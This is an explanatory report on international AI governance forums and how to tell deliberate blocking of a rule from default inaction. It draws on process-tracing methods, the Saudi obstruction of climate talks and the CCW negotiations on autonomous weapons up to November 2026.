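# Why international AI agreements stall: deliberate blocking and default inaction

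## How international AI rules are made, and where they stop

International rules on artificial intelligence are commitments governments make to one another about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, may build and use AI. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade and have produced many documents but little law. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's finding that "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" exist without any comprehensive global framework to coordinate them. Lack of attention no longer explains much of this. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

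Much of the recent concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, which makes rules harder to draft. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that holds, this capacity would double roughly three to six times during a two-year negotiation.

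Autonomous weapons are a separate subject with a longer diplomatic history. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Some of these weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

### What each instrument binds anyone to do

Among the instruments that governments commonly use for AI, only treaties are designed to create obligations in international law, and they bind only the states that consent to them. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose specific prohibitions are in protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which ones. Campaigners want a further protocol on autonomous weapons. Companies are not parties to treaties,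 so a treaty applies to them through the national laws that governments pass to carry it out.

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly can set up UN bodies and forums, but it cannot oblige a state to change its weapons policy or regulate its AI companies. In the published draft of its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the Assembly "calls upon" the CCW's parties to work towards completing a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but a party that ignores this call breaks no law. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, in September 2026, was a briefing.

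Political declarations carry no legal obligation, though an endorser that does nothing afterwards risks some embarrassment. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration whose practical measures include a "voluntary and non-binding" platform for sharing tools and benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). The Carolina Principles, a set of guidelines on light regulation, also carry no legal obligation. Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed them in September 2026, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

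A company commitment is a promise by a firm, and its force depends on any contract or law that backs it. The main American arrangements are voluntary and give other governments no rights. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues also list testing agreements between a US government centre and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

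### From agenda to implementation

A rule begins as an item that someone with standing puts on an agenda. That may be a state that sponsors a resolution, or the country in the chair, as when France used its Security Council presidency to schedule the September briefing. Leaders' speeches do not put a subject on the agenda or keep it there. An item lapses unless a resolution carries it forward or a member requests it again, so a subject can drop out without any state speaking against it. The last paragraph of the Assembly's 2025 draft, for example, places autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of the following session.

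The next step is the mandate, the formal decision that fixes what a negotiation may discuss and what kind of result it may produce. The forum's members adopt it under their usual decision rule. Under the CCW's previous mandate, an expert group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (reproduced by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The experts could have agreed on every element and still lacked authority to write a treaty. Mandates also expire. According to participants in the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states, currently has authority to meet only once more. It will end after that meeting if nobody proposes a renewal.

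In the drafting stage, a chair typically circulates a text, and delegations amend it over a fixed number of meeting days. One proposal for the next round of CCW talks provided for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Meetings also need funding. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes an earlier CCW decision that gave the subject ten days in 2022, "finances permitting". If delegations offer no text, or funding falls through, the draft remains unchanged until the mandate expires.

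Adoption means that the participating states accept the text as final, but it does not yet make the text binding. For a declaration, adoption is usually the last formal step. A text that is not adopted has no official standing, though its supporters can take it to another forum.

A treaty requires further steps after its text is agreed. A government signs to show that it intends to join, and under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a treaty requires signatures and has none, it is a finished text that no government has taken up. Some treaties don't require signatures. States join a CCW protocol, for example, by giving notice that they consent to be bound by it.

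A state ratifies a treaty by accepting it as binding, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve any agreement that counts as a treaty under the Constitution. Most multilateral treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications to enter into force. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A treaty can fall short of this minimum for years without any government declaring its opposition.

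Implementation falls to ministries, regulators and sometimes armed forces. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. If neither government builds such a system, the channel may carry very little information. Legislators can also openly postpone implementation. The European Union has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the law is already in force.

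### What a refusal does under each decision rule

Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The chair asks for objections and, if there are none, declares the decision adopted. This requires less than a unanimous vote, because a delegation that dislikes a text can stay silent or not attend. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reports that the United States boycotted the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and that the other members adopted a declaration with climate language the US had long opposed.

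An objection raised during negotiations has much more force, because any one of the CCW's 128 parties can stop a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) repeats the common view that agreements there tend towards the lowest common denominator. Objections can also change single words. In November 2026, some delegations objected to "negotiate" in the new mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

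Some consensus forums can get around a member's objection. When China had reservations about parts of a G20 finance text in 2026, the American presidency issued the text as its own statement, with the agreement of every other member present, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. This works for declarations, but a conference president cannot issue a negotiating mandate in the same way.

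Under majority voting, a state's refusal is recorded but does not block the text. The General Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, a new resolution calling for negotiations won 163 votes in the Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. They lost the vote, but the text is a recommendation, so they remain free to act as they choose. Treaty conferences can also vote, and the Vienna Convention's default is that a treaty text is adopted by two-thirds of the states present and voting. An outvoted state can then lose its veto over the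 text, but it still does not have to join the treaty.

States that want a rule can avoid a veto by writing and signing an agreement among themselves, while the others stay out. Supporters of the bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions took this route, and Human Rights Watch has proposed it for autonomous weapons. A state that refuses to join can't block the agreement, but how much its absence matters depends on which state it is. According to the UN panel, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A frontier AI agreement among all the other states would cover only about a tenth of that computing power.

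### The main forums in December 2026

The table gives the position in early December 2026, and several entries will soon change. G20 leaders are due to take up the Carolina Principles at their summit in Florida this month. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. The next AI summit follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The newest entry is the understanding that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides describe its scope differently. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary speaks of human involvement in military decisions, while China's state news agency quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control in general. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding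 would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

| Forum | Decision rule | Latest result | Stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus among 128 parties | 21 November 2026: two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons | Drafting, with the legal nature still open | Los Angeles Times; Yeni Şafak |
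| UN General Assembly | Majority vote on recommendations | 29 October 2026: First Committee calls for negotiations on autonomous weapons, 163 to 5 | Agenda: a call for negotiations, which the CCW has not opened | Løvold; Hürriyet Daily News |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion, with no power to make binding rules | July 2026: first session | Agenda | Tanner and colleagues |
| G20 | Consensus | 2 September 2026: ministers endorse the non-binding Carolina Principles | Adoption by ministers; leaders still to decide | Eastland |
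| AI summits | Each government endorses or declines | February 2026: New Delhi declaration, 88 endorsers | Adoption of a voluntary text | Business Standard |
| Council of Europe | Committee of Ministers adopts the text; each state then chooses whether to join | AI convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Signature and ratification | The convention's text |
| US–China talks | Both governments must agree | 19 November 2026: understanding on human control of military AI, after September's agreement on an incident channel | Early implementation, with the details missing | Rediff; The Straits Times |

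### Stall, blocking, default inaction, opting out

A proposal for an international rule has stalled when it stops advancing at an identifiable stage, whatever the cause. Blocking is open or hidden action by a state to stop a proposed rule or empty it of content. Default inaction is a stall that occurs because nobody does what the next stage requires, and it can happen without anyone intending to stop the rule. Opting out means declining to join an agreement that other states go ahead with. This does not stall the agreement, though the state's absence may make it much less useful.

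Deliberate blocking and default inaction can look identical from outside. Suppose the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027 and never again. Several governments may have signalled that they would fight a renewal, leading the likely sponsors to give up, or every supporter may have assumed that another would write the resolution. The UN calendar for 2028 would be the same in both cases. Similarly, if a treaty is two ratifications short of its threshold, the parliaments that have not ratified it may be hostile or merely busy. If a treaty enters into force without a particular state, that state has opted out, but its absence does not show whether it also tried to stop the text earlier.

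A signed or adopted text can still be the result of blocking, because a state can let a decision through once the wording no longer constrains it. The Geneva conference of November 2026 produced an agreement. Around 100 states had backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Activists accused military powers of blocking stronger language. But Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven countries that had proposed opening negotiations, complained to the Associated Press that "Diplomats are very slow." Both explanations may be true. The outcome, two more years and a softer verb, is consistent with either, so choosing between them requires evidence from before the decision, starting with who asked for the verb to change.

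## How to tell blocking from inaction

The delegations in Geneva that objected to the word "negotiate" may have wanted to prevent a treaty, or they may have wanted more time before committing to one. Only the first motive would count as blocking. Their objection may also have made no difference, since the conference might have settled on a weak mandate without it. Explaining a stall therefore requires asking both whether a state intended to stop the rule and whether it was pivotal, meaning that a change in its position alone would have changed the outcome.

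### Intent and pivotality

Pivotality is easiest to see in a vote. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern compare an election won 6–5 with one won 11–0. Each of the six winning votes was decisive in the first election, but no vote was decisive in the second, because any one voter could have switched without changing the result. They score each voter's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's became decisive. Each winning voter therefore scores 1 at 6–5, where N is zero, and 1/6 at 11–0, where five others must switch first. They deliberately leave intentions out of the definition, which makes it useful for thinking about pivotality alone.

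Under the consensus rule, a lone objector is pivotal and scores 1. If three states object, each scores 1/3, and none is pivotal because two objections would remain if any one state withdrew. The three have still stopped the text together, so a stall without a pivotal state is not necessarily default inaction. The score also doesn't measure power. In a variant from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter with one vote scores 1/2 alongside a voter who controls 1,000, provided the larger voter can split those votes.

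The clearest of the four possible cases is a state that wants to stop a rule and can do it alone. An example is the only objector at a conference that decides by consensus, acting on its government's instructions to prevent any mandate. But a state can also try to block a proposal that would have failed anyway. Suppose a government instructs its delegates to object at the final session, and the session never takes place because the members have not paid for it. The government intended to block the proposal, but the stall is default inaction. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's degree of responsibility for breaking the bottle is zero, although his rock would have broken it a moment later.

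A state can also be pivotal without wanting to stop an agreement. If a treaty needs one more ratification, any signatory that could supply it is pivotal, including one whose parliament has not found time to debate it. A lone objector is also pivotal, but it may want the rule, hold out for better terms and misjudge how long the others will wait. That state has bargained hard and failed, which is different from blocking. The remaining case is the most common, and any stall includes many states that neither opposed the rule nor could have rescued it alone.

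To judge whether a state was pivotal, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently, and occasionally there is a real case to compare. The G20 adopted its climate language in Johannesburg once the United States stayed away, which suggests that the American objection had kept it out. Votes in another forum can also help. Five states voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, so if one of them objected in the CCW, others may have shared its objection.

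### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders usually have to infer a government's intentions from what its delegates do, and most of what delegates do also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes | A state's public position, and how many others share it | Consensus decisions leave no count, and voting against a text that will pass anyway costs little |
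| Procedural objections | Who used up meeting time, and at what point | Small delegations have real trouble with late or overlapping meetings |
| Amendments that empty a text | Which obligations a state wanted to remove | The state may plan to trade the amendment away |
| Rival proposals | Whether a state offers another route to the same goal | A sincere proposal can divide supporters as effectively as a cynical one |
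| Effort spent | Whether a state sends experts, offers wording and attends small drafting meetings | Poor or uninterested governments also do little |
| Behaviour after an objection has been met | Whether the stated reason was the real one | A state may accept a revision because the revision has emptied the text |
| Leaked or later-opened records | Delegates' instructions, and the reasons officials gave one another | Leaks are selective, and officials also write to protect themselves |

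While talks are still running, the most useful evidence is usually how a state behaves after others have met its objection. A delegation that refuses to discuss a draft without a translation should be willing to discuss it once the translation arrives. If it then objects that the item is not on the agenda, and later objects to the hour, the translation was probably a pretext. Acceptance is harder to interpret, because a state that agrees to a revised text may have got the one change it needed or may have removed everything it disliked. The analyst has to compare the two drafts to find out.

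Internal records are the best evidence of intent, though people write them for a purpose. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) advises researchers to treat testimony only as evidence that a particular source made a statement, and to ask how likely that source was to make it under each explanation. In the paper's example, a presidential adviser says a pension reform passed because of the president's public appeals. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed the legislature, and the adviser might well tell the same story if that were true. Frederico Meyer's remark about slow diplomats needs similar care, because an ambassador who still needs every other delegation's agreement has a reason to blame slowness even if somebody was blocking.

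All of this evidence depends on someone having put forward a proposal. In a non-decision, a demand never gets that far, so there may be no vote or objection to examine.

### Testing explanations with process tracing

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event by checking each candidate explanation against the traces it should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) suggests starting with a narrative or a timeline. For a stalled agreement, the order of events alone can rule out some explanations, since an objection that a state raised after the mandate expired can't have caused the expiry.

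Two tests are the most useful for telling blocking from inaction. A hoop test uses evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. For instance, a state can't have blocked a proposal unless it knew about it and had a chance to act before it lapsed. Meeting both conditions keeps the explanation possible, but the same is true for every other state that was in the room. A smoking-gun test uses evidence that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, such as an instruction from a foreign ministry to prevent a mandate whatever its wording. Such an instruction is close to proof of intent, but governments rarely publish them, so failing to find one usually means little.

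The weight of a clue can depend on what the analyst already knows. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, Straker, dies. Holmes finds a surgical knife with the body. If such a knife is exceptionally unusual, it is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that Straker planned to injure the horse. If it is only somewhat unusual, it is a "straw in the wind", a clue that makes the hypothesis more plausible without confirming it. Similarly, an analyst who knows how often a delegation walks out of drafting meetings can better judge whether a particular walkout indicates deliberate blocking. Single clues that confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others are rare, so Collier recommends combining tests to rule out explanations one by one, then checking how well the weaker clues fit those that remain.

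Hoop tests also differ in difficulty, and Mahoney (2012) explains in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that passing one means more when the required trace is rare. His example is the claim that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, female literacy and life expectancy there should be fairly high, which is unusual among poor Indian states, so finding this gives the claim real support. In a negotiation, criticism of a draft is an easy test to pass because nearly every delegation criticises drafts. Raising a new objection each time the others satisfy the previous one is much less common, so it is stronger evidence of blocking. Mahoney applies the same reasoning to a missing smoking gun. If a ministry's files are open and complete, they should contain many instructions to its delegates, and finding none directed against the rule would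 considerably weaken the case that it was blocking.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests, because evidence favours one explanation over another by degrees. They also insist that researchers name the rival explanations. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "Not blocking" is too vague to test because it could mean that everyone forgot the item, or that the objecting government was bargaining for a text inside its win-set, the range of agreements that would win the domestic approval it needs. An open objection would be surprising if everyone had forgotten the item, but normal if the government was bargaining. Explanations can also overlap, since a proposal may have both a determined opponent and supporters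 who neglect it. In that case, Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing specific mixtures, such as "mostly blocking" or "both about equally".

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example and its probabilities are invented. A consensus forum is considering a rule that would require governments to report serious AI incidents. One state objects that the item was not properly on the agenda. Months later it accepts a revised text, but the forum's mandate expires before it can adopt anything. Suppose the only plausible explanations for the failure are blocking by this state and default inaction, and the analyst initially considers them equally likely (odds of 1 to 1).

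Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. To apply it, the analyst multiplies the current odds of blocking versus inaction by the probability of the new evidence under blocking, divided by its probability under inaction. Suppose the odds start even, and a state would raise a procedural objection with probability 0.6 under blocking and 0.1 under inaction. The ratio is 6, so an objection moves the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of blocking. Suppose the state later accepts a revised text, which has probability 0.2 under blocking and 0.5 under inaction. That ratio is 0.4, so the odds fall to 6 × 0.4, or 2.4 to 1. The probability of blocking is then 2.4 divided by 3.4, or about 71%.

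Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Under both blocking and inaction, a state would have to be just as likely to accept the revision whether or not it had objected earlier. This is doubtful, because a government that has objected in public may be more reluctant to give way. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each later piece of evidence given the earlier ones. If a blocking state that has already objected would accept the revision with probability 0.1, and the figure under inaction stays at 0.5, the odds end at 1.2 to 1, or about 55%.

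The result also depends on the starting odds. With the original figures, an analyst who began at 1 to 4 against blocking would finish at 0.6 to 1, or about a 38% probability of blocking. Fairfield and Charman also express the strength of evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound. The two clues together amount to a little under 4 decibels in favour of blocking. The smallest change in volume a listener notices is about 3 decibels, and Fairfield and Charman suggest roughly 30, or odds of 1,000 to 1, as decisive.

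An obvious criticism is that nobody knows whether the first probability is 0.6 or 0.4, and Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers to this kind of evidence is partly arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics' concerns about the method's drawbacks and how to carry it out, gives a more optimistic view of its uses. The arithmetic is most helpful when two people disagree, because it shows whether they differ over the starting odds or over what a particular objection means. It also keeps analysts from treating a procedural objection as proof. The 71% is only the probability that the state was blocking. To decide whether the state was pivotal, the analyst would need to know whether anyone else was ready to object and whether the forum had enough meeting days left to finish.

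### How researchers documented Saudi obstruction

The climate negotiations have gone on for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to examine one state's conduct in detail. The classic study is *Striving for No* (2008) by Joanna Depledge, who had worked for the UN climate secretariat and for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a neutral service that reports on the talks daily. She defines systematic obstructionism as "the sustained and aggressive use of obstructionist tactics over time", directed at the general thrust of the negotiations and not merely at one or two issues. A single objection doesn't meet this definition, however disruptive it is. The requirement that obstruction target the general thrust of the talks also separates it from ordinary hard bargaining. A hard bargainer fights over particular clauses to get an agreement on better terms, and its resistance should ease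 once it gets them.

*Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) extends the account to three decades. Its earliest example is from the early 1990s, when Saudi Arabia and its allies in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, refused to accept any form of majority voting on climate decisions. Governments have never resolved the dispute, so they still take almost all substantive decisions by consensus, which has given every later objection more force.

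Other conduct is hard to explain as a search for better terms. At a 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia fought a sentence about human influence on the climate in a report by the UN's climate science panel, yet it skipped some of the smaller meetings that the panel had convened to settle the wording. This attempt to block failed, and the panel adopted the sentence. On aviation and shipping, Saudi negotiators have refused to engage, opposed workshops and technical studies, and objected to letting the two UN agencies responsible for those industries speak at climate meetings. Depledge and colleagues report that the climate talks have made virtually no progress on either subject in thirty years.

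Saudi delegates have also made progress on other countries' priorities depend on progress on their own, above all on "response measures", meaning the harm that climate policy may do to oil exporters' economies. Trading one issue for another is normal in diplomacy, but these trades look like obstruction because the Saudis usually demanded something the other parties could not accept, according to Suraje Dessai, a researcher on OPEC's role in the talks whom Depledge and colleagues quote. Donor governments did not want to compensate Saudi Arabia for lost oil revenue, and aid to help vulnerable countries adapt to climate change moved more slowly because the Saudis had tied the two issues.

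The follow-up also cites a count by the researcher Morten Flisnes, who found 45 acts of Saudi obstruction between 2012 and 2018 in the Bulletin's reports. The count leaves out closed meetings and anything Saudi Arabia did through a coalition, so the true figure is probably much higher. But Flisnes also includes delays on minor items that were meant to win leverage on more important ones, a tactic many hard bargainers use. The acts also vary in effect, from repeating a point, which wastes an afternoon, to refusing to negotiate, which can deadlock an item. The total would be more informative alongside totals for other countries. The skipped drafting meetings and the demands that nobody could meet are stronger evidence of intent.

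Saudi Arabia tends to stay quiet when quarrels between other parties, such as the United States and China, are already slowing the talks, according to Depledge and colleagues. A delegation that cared about proper procedure for its own sake would presumably complain regardless of the pace of the talks, so the silence supports the view that Saudi Arabia's objections are tactical. It also means that Saudi Arabia was probably not pivotal in the slow years, whatever it wanted.

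### Errors of attribution

Objecting in public can damage a state's reputation, so the loudest objector may simply be the state that minds this least. Depledge and colleagues describe Saudi Arabia as unconcerned about such damage, and they add that the United States and other oil exporters often benefit from what its delegates obtain. If some of those governments would have objected had Saudi Arabia given way, then Saudi Arabia was blocking without being pivotal, and persuading it to relent would only have led another government to object.

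Silent opponents are states that oppose a proposal but leave the open objection to another state. They are easy to miss because the usual records consist of what delegations said. They are easiest to find when the open objector is absent or changes its mind. A state that then raises a difficulty it had never mentioned was probably opposed all along. Silence alone does not prove opposition, since a government with no view of a proposal may also say nothing.

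Public support can be insincere too, and even the other negotiators may not notice. In *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013), 38 students negotiated in pairs over a factory expansion, one as a company and the other as a government agency. Each pair held three 20-minute online sessions over a week. Some company negotiators stood to gain by keeping the talks going without reaching a deal, because they knew that the agency's official would soon retire and that the successor would offer better terms. Nobody told them which tactics to use. Two of the nine pairs with such a negotiator reached an agreement, compared with nine of the ten pairs in which both sides had reason to settle.

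The insincere negotiators took about 27 minutes to make a first concrete offer, compared with about 17 for the sincere ones, and made half as many statements about the matters in dispute. They cited outside constraints, such as demanding superiors or shareholders, about seven times as often, although their instructions included none. Four of the nine sent a representative without the authority to sign, which no sincere negotiator did. The insincere negotiators also made more statements about cooperation, an average of 5.4 against 2.2. Their partners, the agency negotiators, did not detect the insincerity. They rated how much the other side wanted no agreement at all on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.2 for insincere partners and 2.0 for sincere ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

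The study had only 19 pairs of students, so its exact figures shouldn't be applied to diplomacy. It also compared people who wanted a deal with people who wanted none, and had no group that simply didn't care. Warm words about an agreement are still poor evidence that a government wants one. But these signs are more useful for detecting false enthusiasm than for telling blocking from inaction, because a delegation without instructions from its capital would also make few concrete offers.

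The last common error is to infer intent from benefit. Oil and gas provide about half of Saudi Arabia's GDP and 70% of its export income, so it gains from slow climate talks. But Norway is also a large oil and gas exporter, and it has not behaved the same way. In "Silver Blaze", an unpaid bill for an expensive dress suggests that Straker needed money and so had a motive to harm the horse. Collier classes that clue as a straw in the wind, and motive is no stronger as evidence in a stalled AI negotiation. A government with a large AI industry may gain some freedom whenever a proposed rule fails, but the gain is the same whether the government blocked the rule or the sponsors forgot to renew the mandate.

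## Vetoes and procedural delay: the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and the UN General Assembly has voted on the same subject. Analysts can therefore compare how states behave when a single objection can block a decision and when it cannot. Russia obstructed the November 2026 conference, and most accounts blame it, but it is less clear that states would have agreed to a treaty mandate otherwise.

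### How one state can stop a consensus forum

A CCW meeting opens by adopting an agenda and confirming its rules of procedure, and both steps need consensus. If a state objects, the chair can suspend the meeting and consult delegations informally, but the meeting can't take decisions until the objector gives way. The objector doesn't have to mention weapons. In 2022 the expert group on autonomous weapons resorted to an informal format in March and adopted its agenda only on 25 July, according to the United Nations (2022). For the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists 32 speaking turns by delegates and the chair on the agenda and the rules before the meeting went informal, including six by Russia.

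In 2024 Russia complained about observers, such as campaign groups, which may attend CCW meetings but have no part in decisions. It wanted each non-governmental body to speak only once, in a special segment after states had finished all the substantive items, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings. Russia gave its reasons again in September 2026, at the committee preparing the November conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), its delegate said observers had used earlier meetings to make "accusatory, politicized statements" against states. He accepted the rules for that committee alone, on condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused nobody. He added that this set no precedent, which left Russia free to raise the same objection in November.

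Once delegates have settled the agenda, the same state can object to the mandate. It can reject the verb that describes the work, the noun that describes the result, or the deadline. It can also object to the final report, which records the conference's decisions, because delegates adopt the report by consensus too and can ask for changes to any paragraph.

All of this uses up meeting time, which matters more to the states that want a result than to a state content without one. As the deadline approaches, the supporters must choose between a weaker text and no text. The pressure is greatest at a review conference, held only every five years. However, the parties also meet annually and can set a new mandate then, as they did in 2023.

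Repeated obstruction can also make chairing a forum so unpleasant that few people volunteer, even if nobody intends that effect. The Eastern European countries gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, then failed to find a candidate. The Western group put forward a Swiss ambassador in June, five months before the conference opened. Reaching Critical Will (2025) found the reluctance unsurprising, given how often some states had prevented substantive debate on procedural grounds.

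### The arithmetic of 128 consents

Suppose each of the CCW's 128 parties accepts a text with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of consensus is then p¹²⁸, which is about 28% if p is 0.99 and about 88% if p is 0.999. For an even chance of consensus, each state would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept.

In the same model, with p at 0.99, exactly one state objects about 36% of the time, and two or more object about 37% of the time. A lone objector is therefore responsible for roughly half of the failures.

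A conference also takes several decisions by consensus. If it needs five, and each party independently accepts each one with probability 0.999, all five pass only about 53% of the time. Procedural objections are therefore useful to an opponent, because they give the forum more chances to fail.

States do not decide independently, however. African parties and EU members often coordinate, and if the 128 parties acted as ten blocs, each accepting with probability 0.99, they would reach consensus about 90% of the time. Chairs also consult delegations and revise a draft before asking for objections, so the final text is more likely to be accepted than the first draft was. The model also cannot account for opponents who stay silent, because their decision to speak depends on whether another state has already objected.

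Assuming that every state is equally likely to accept is just as unrealistic. If 127 states each accept with probability 0.999 and the last accepts with probability 0.1, they reach consensus only about 9% of the time. In that case, the number of parties matters much less than the one determined opponent.

### From the first meetings to the failed mandate of 2021

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, held them in each of the next three years, and set up a formal expert group in 2016. The guiding principles that followed in 2019 affirm that international law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

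At the 2021 Review Conference, most parties wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures". An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct also failed, for lack of support. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule.

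If Human Rights Watch is right about the four states, no single one of them was decisive in 2021. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) also reports opposition from Russia, the United States and other countries, and lists Israel among the states against restrictions.

### What the September 2026 session removed

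The expert group's next mandate, to formulate elements of an instrument, gave it thirty meeting days between 2024 and 2026. At the start of the March 2026 session, just over 40 states favoured opening negotiations based on the chair's draft. By the end of that week more than 70 did, many of them African, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation.

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September, after heavy cuts. Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version does not mention the design and development of the weapons, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed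 a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The report still says that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment", but this is a general standard rather than a specific duty to check targets before each strike. Russia says each state should choose its own forms of control.

Removing the specific duties could have been a way to block a deal or a condition for accepting one. The conduct of Russia and the United States after they got their changes helps to distinguish the two. Both governments praised the September report, and the United States then discussed how to organise the work on an instrument. Russia still refused in November to negotiate on the basis of a text it had helped to rewrite, which fits blocking better than bargaining.

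The First Committee voted in October, between the two Geneva meetings, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The 163 votes in favour almost matched the count for the Assembly's 2025 resolution, even though that resolution had only asked states to finish the elements and the new text called for negotiations. But voting for a recommendation commits a state to little, and the count doesn't show how many of the 163 would have insisted on a binding treaty in Geneva.

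### The Review Conference of 16 to 21 November

Delegations arrived with three plans. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The chair of the committee handling the subject had proposed a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

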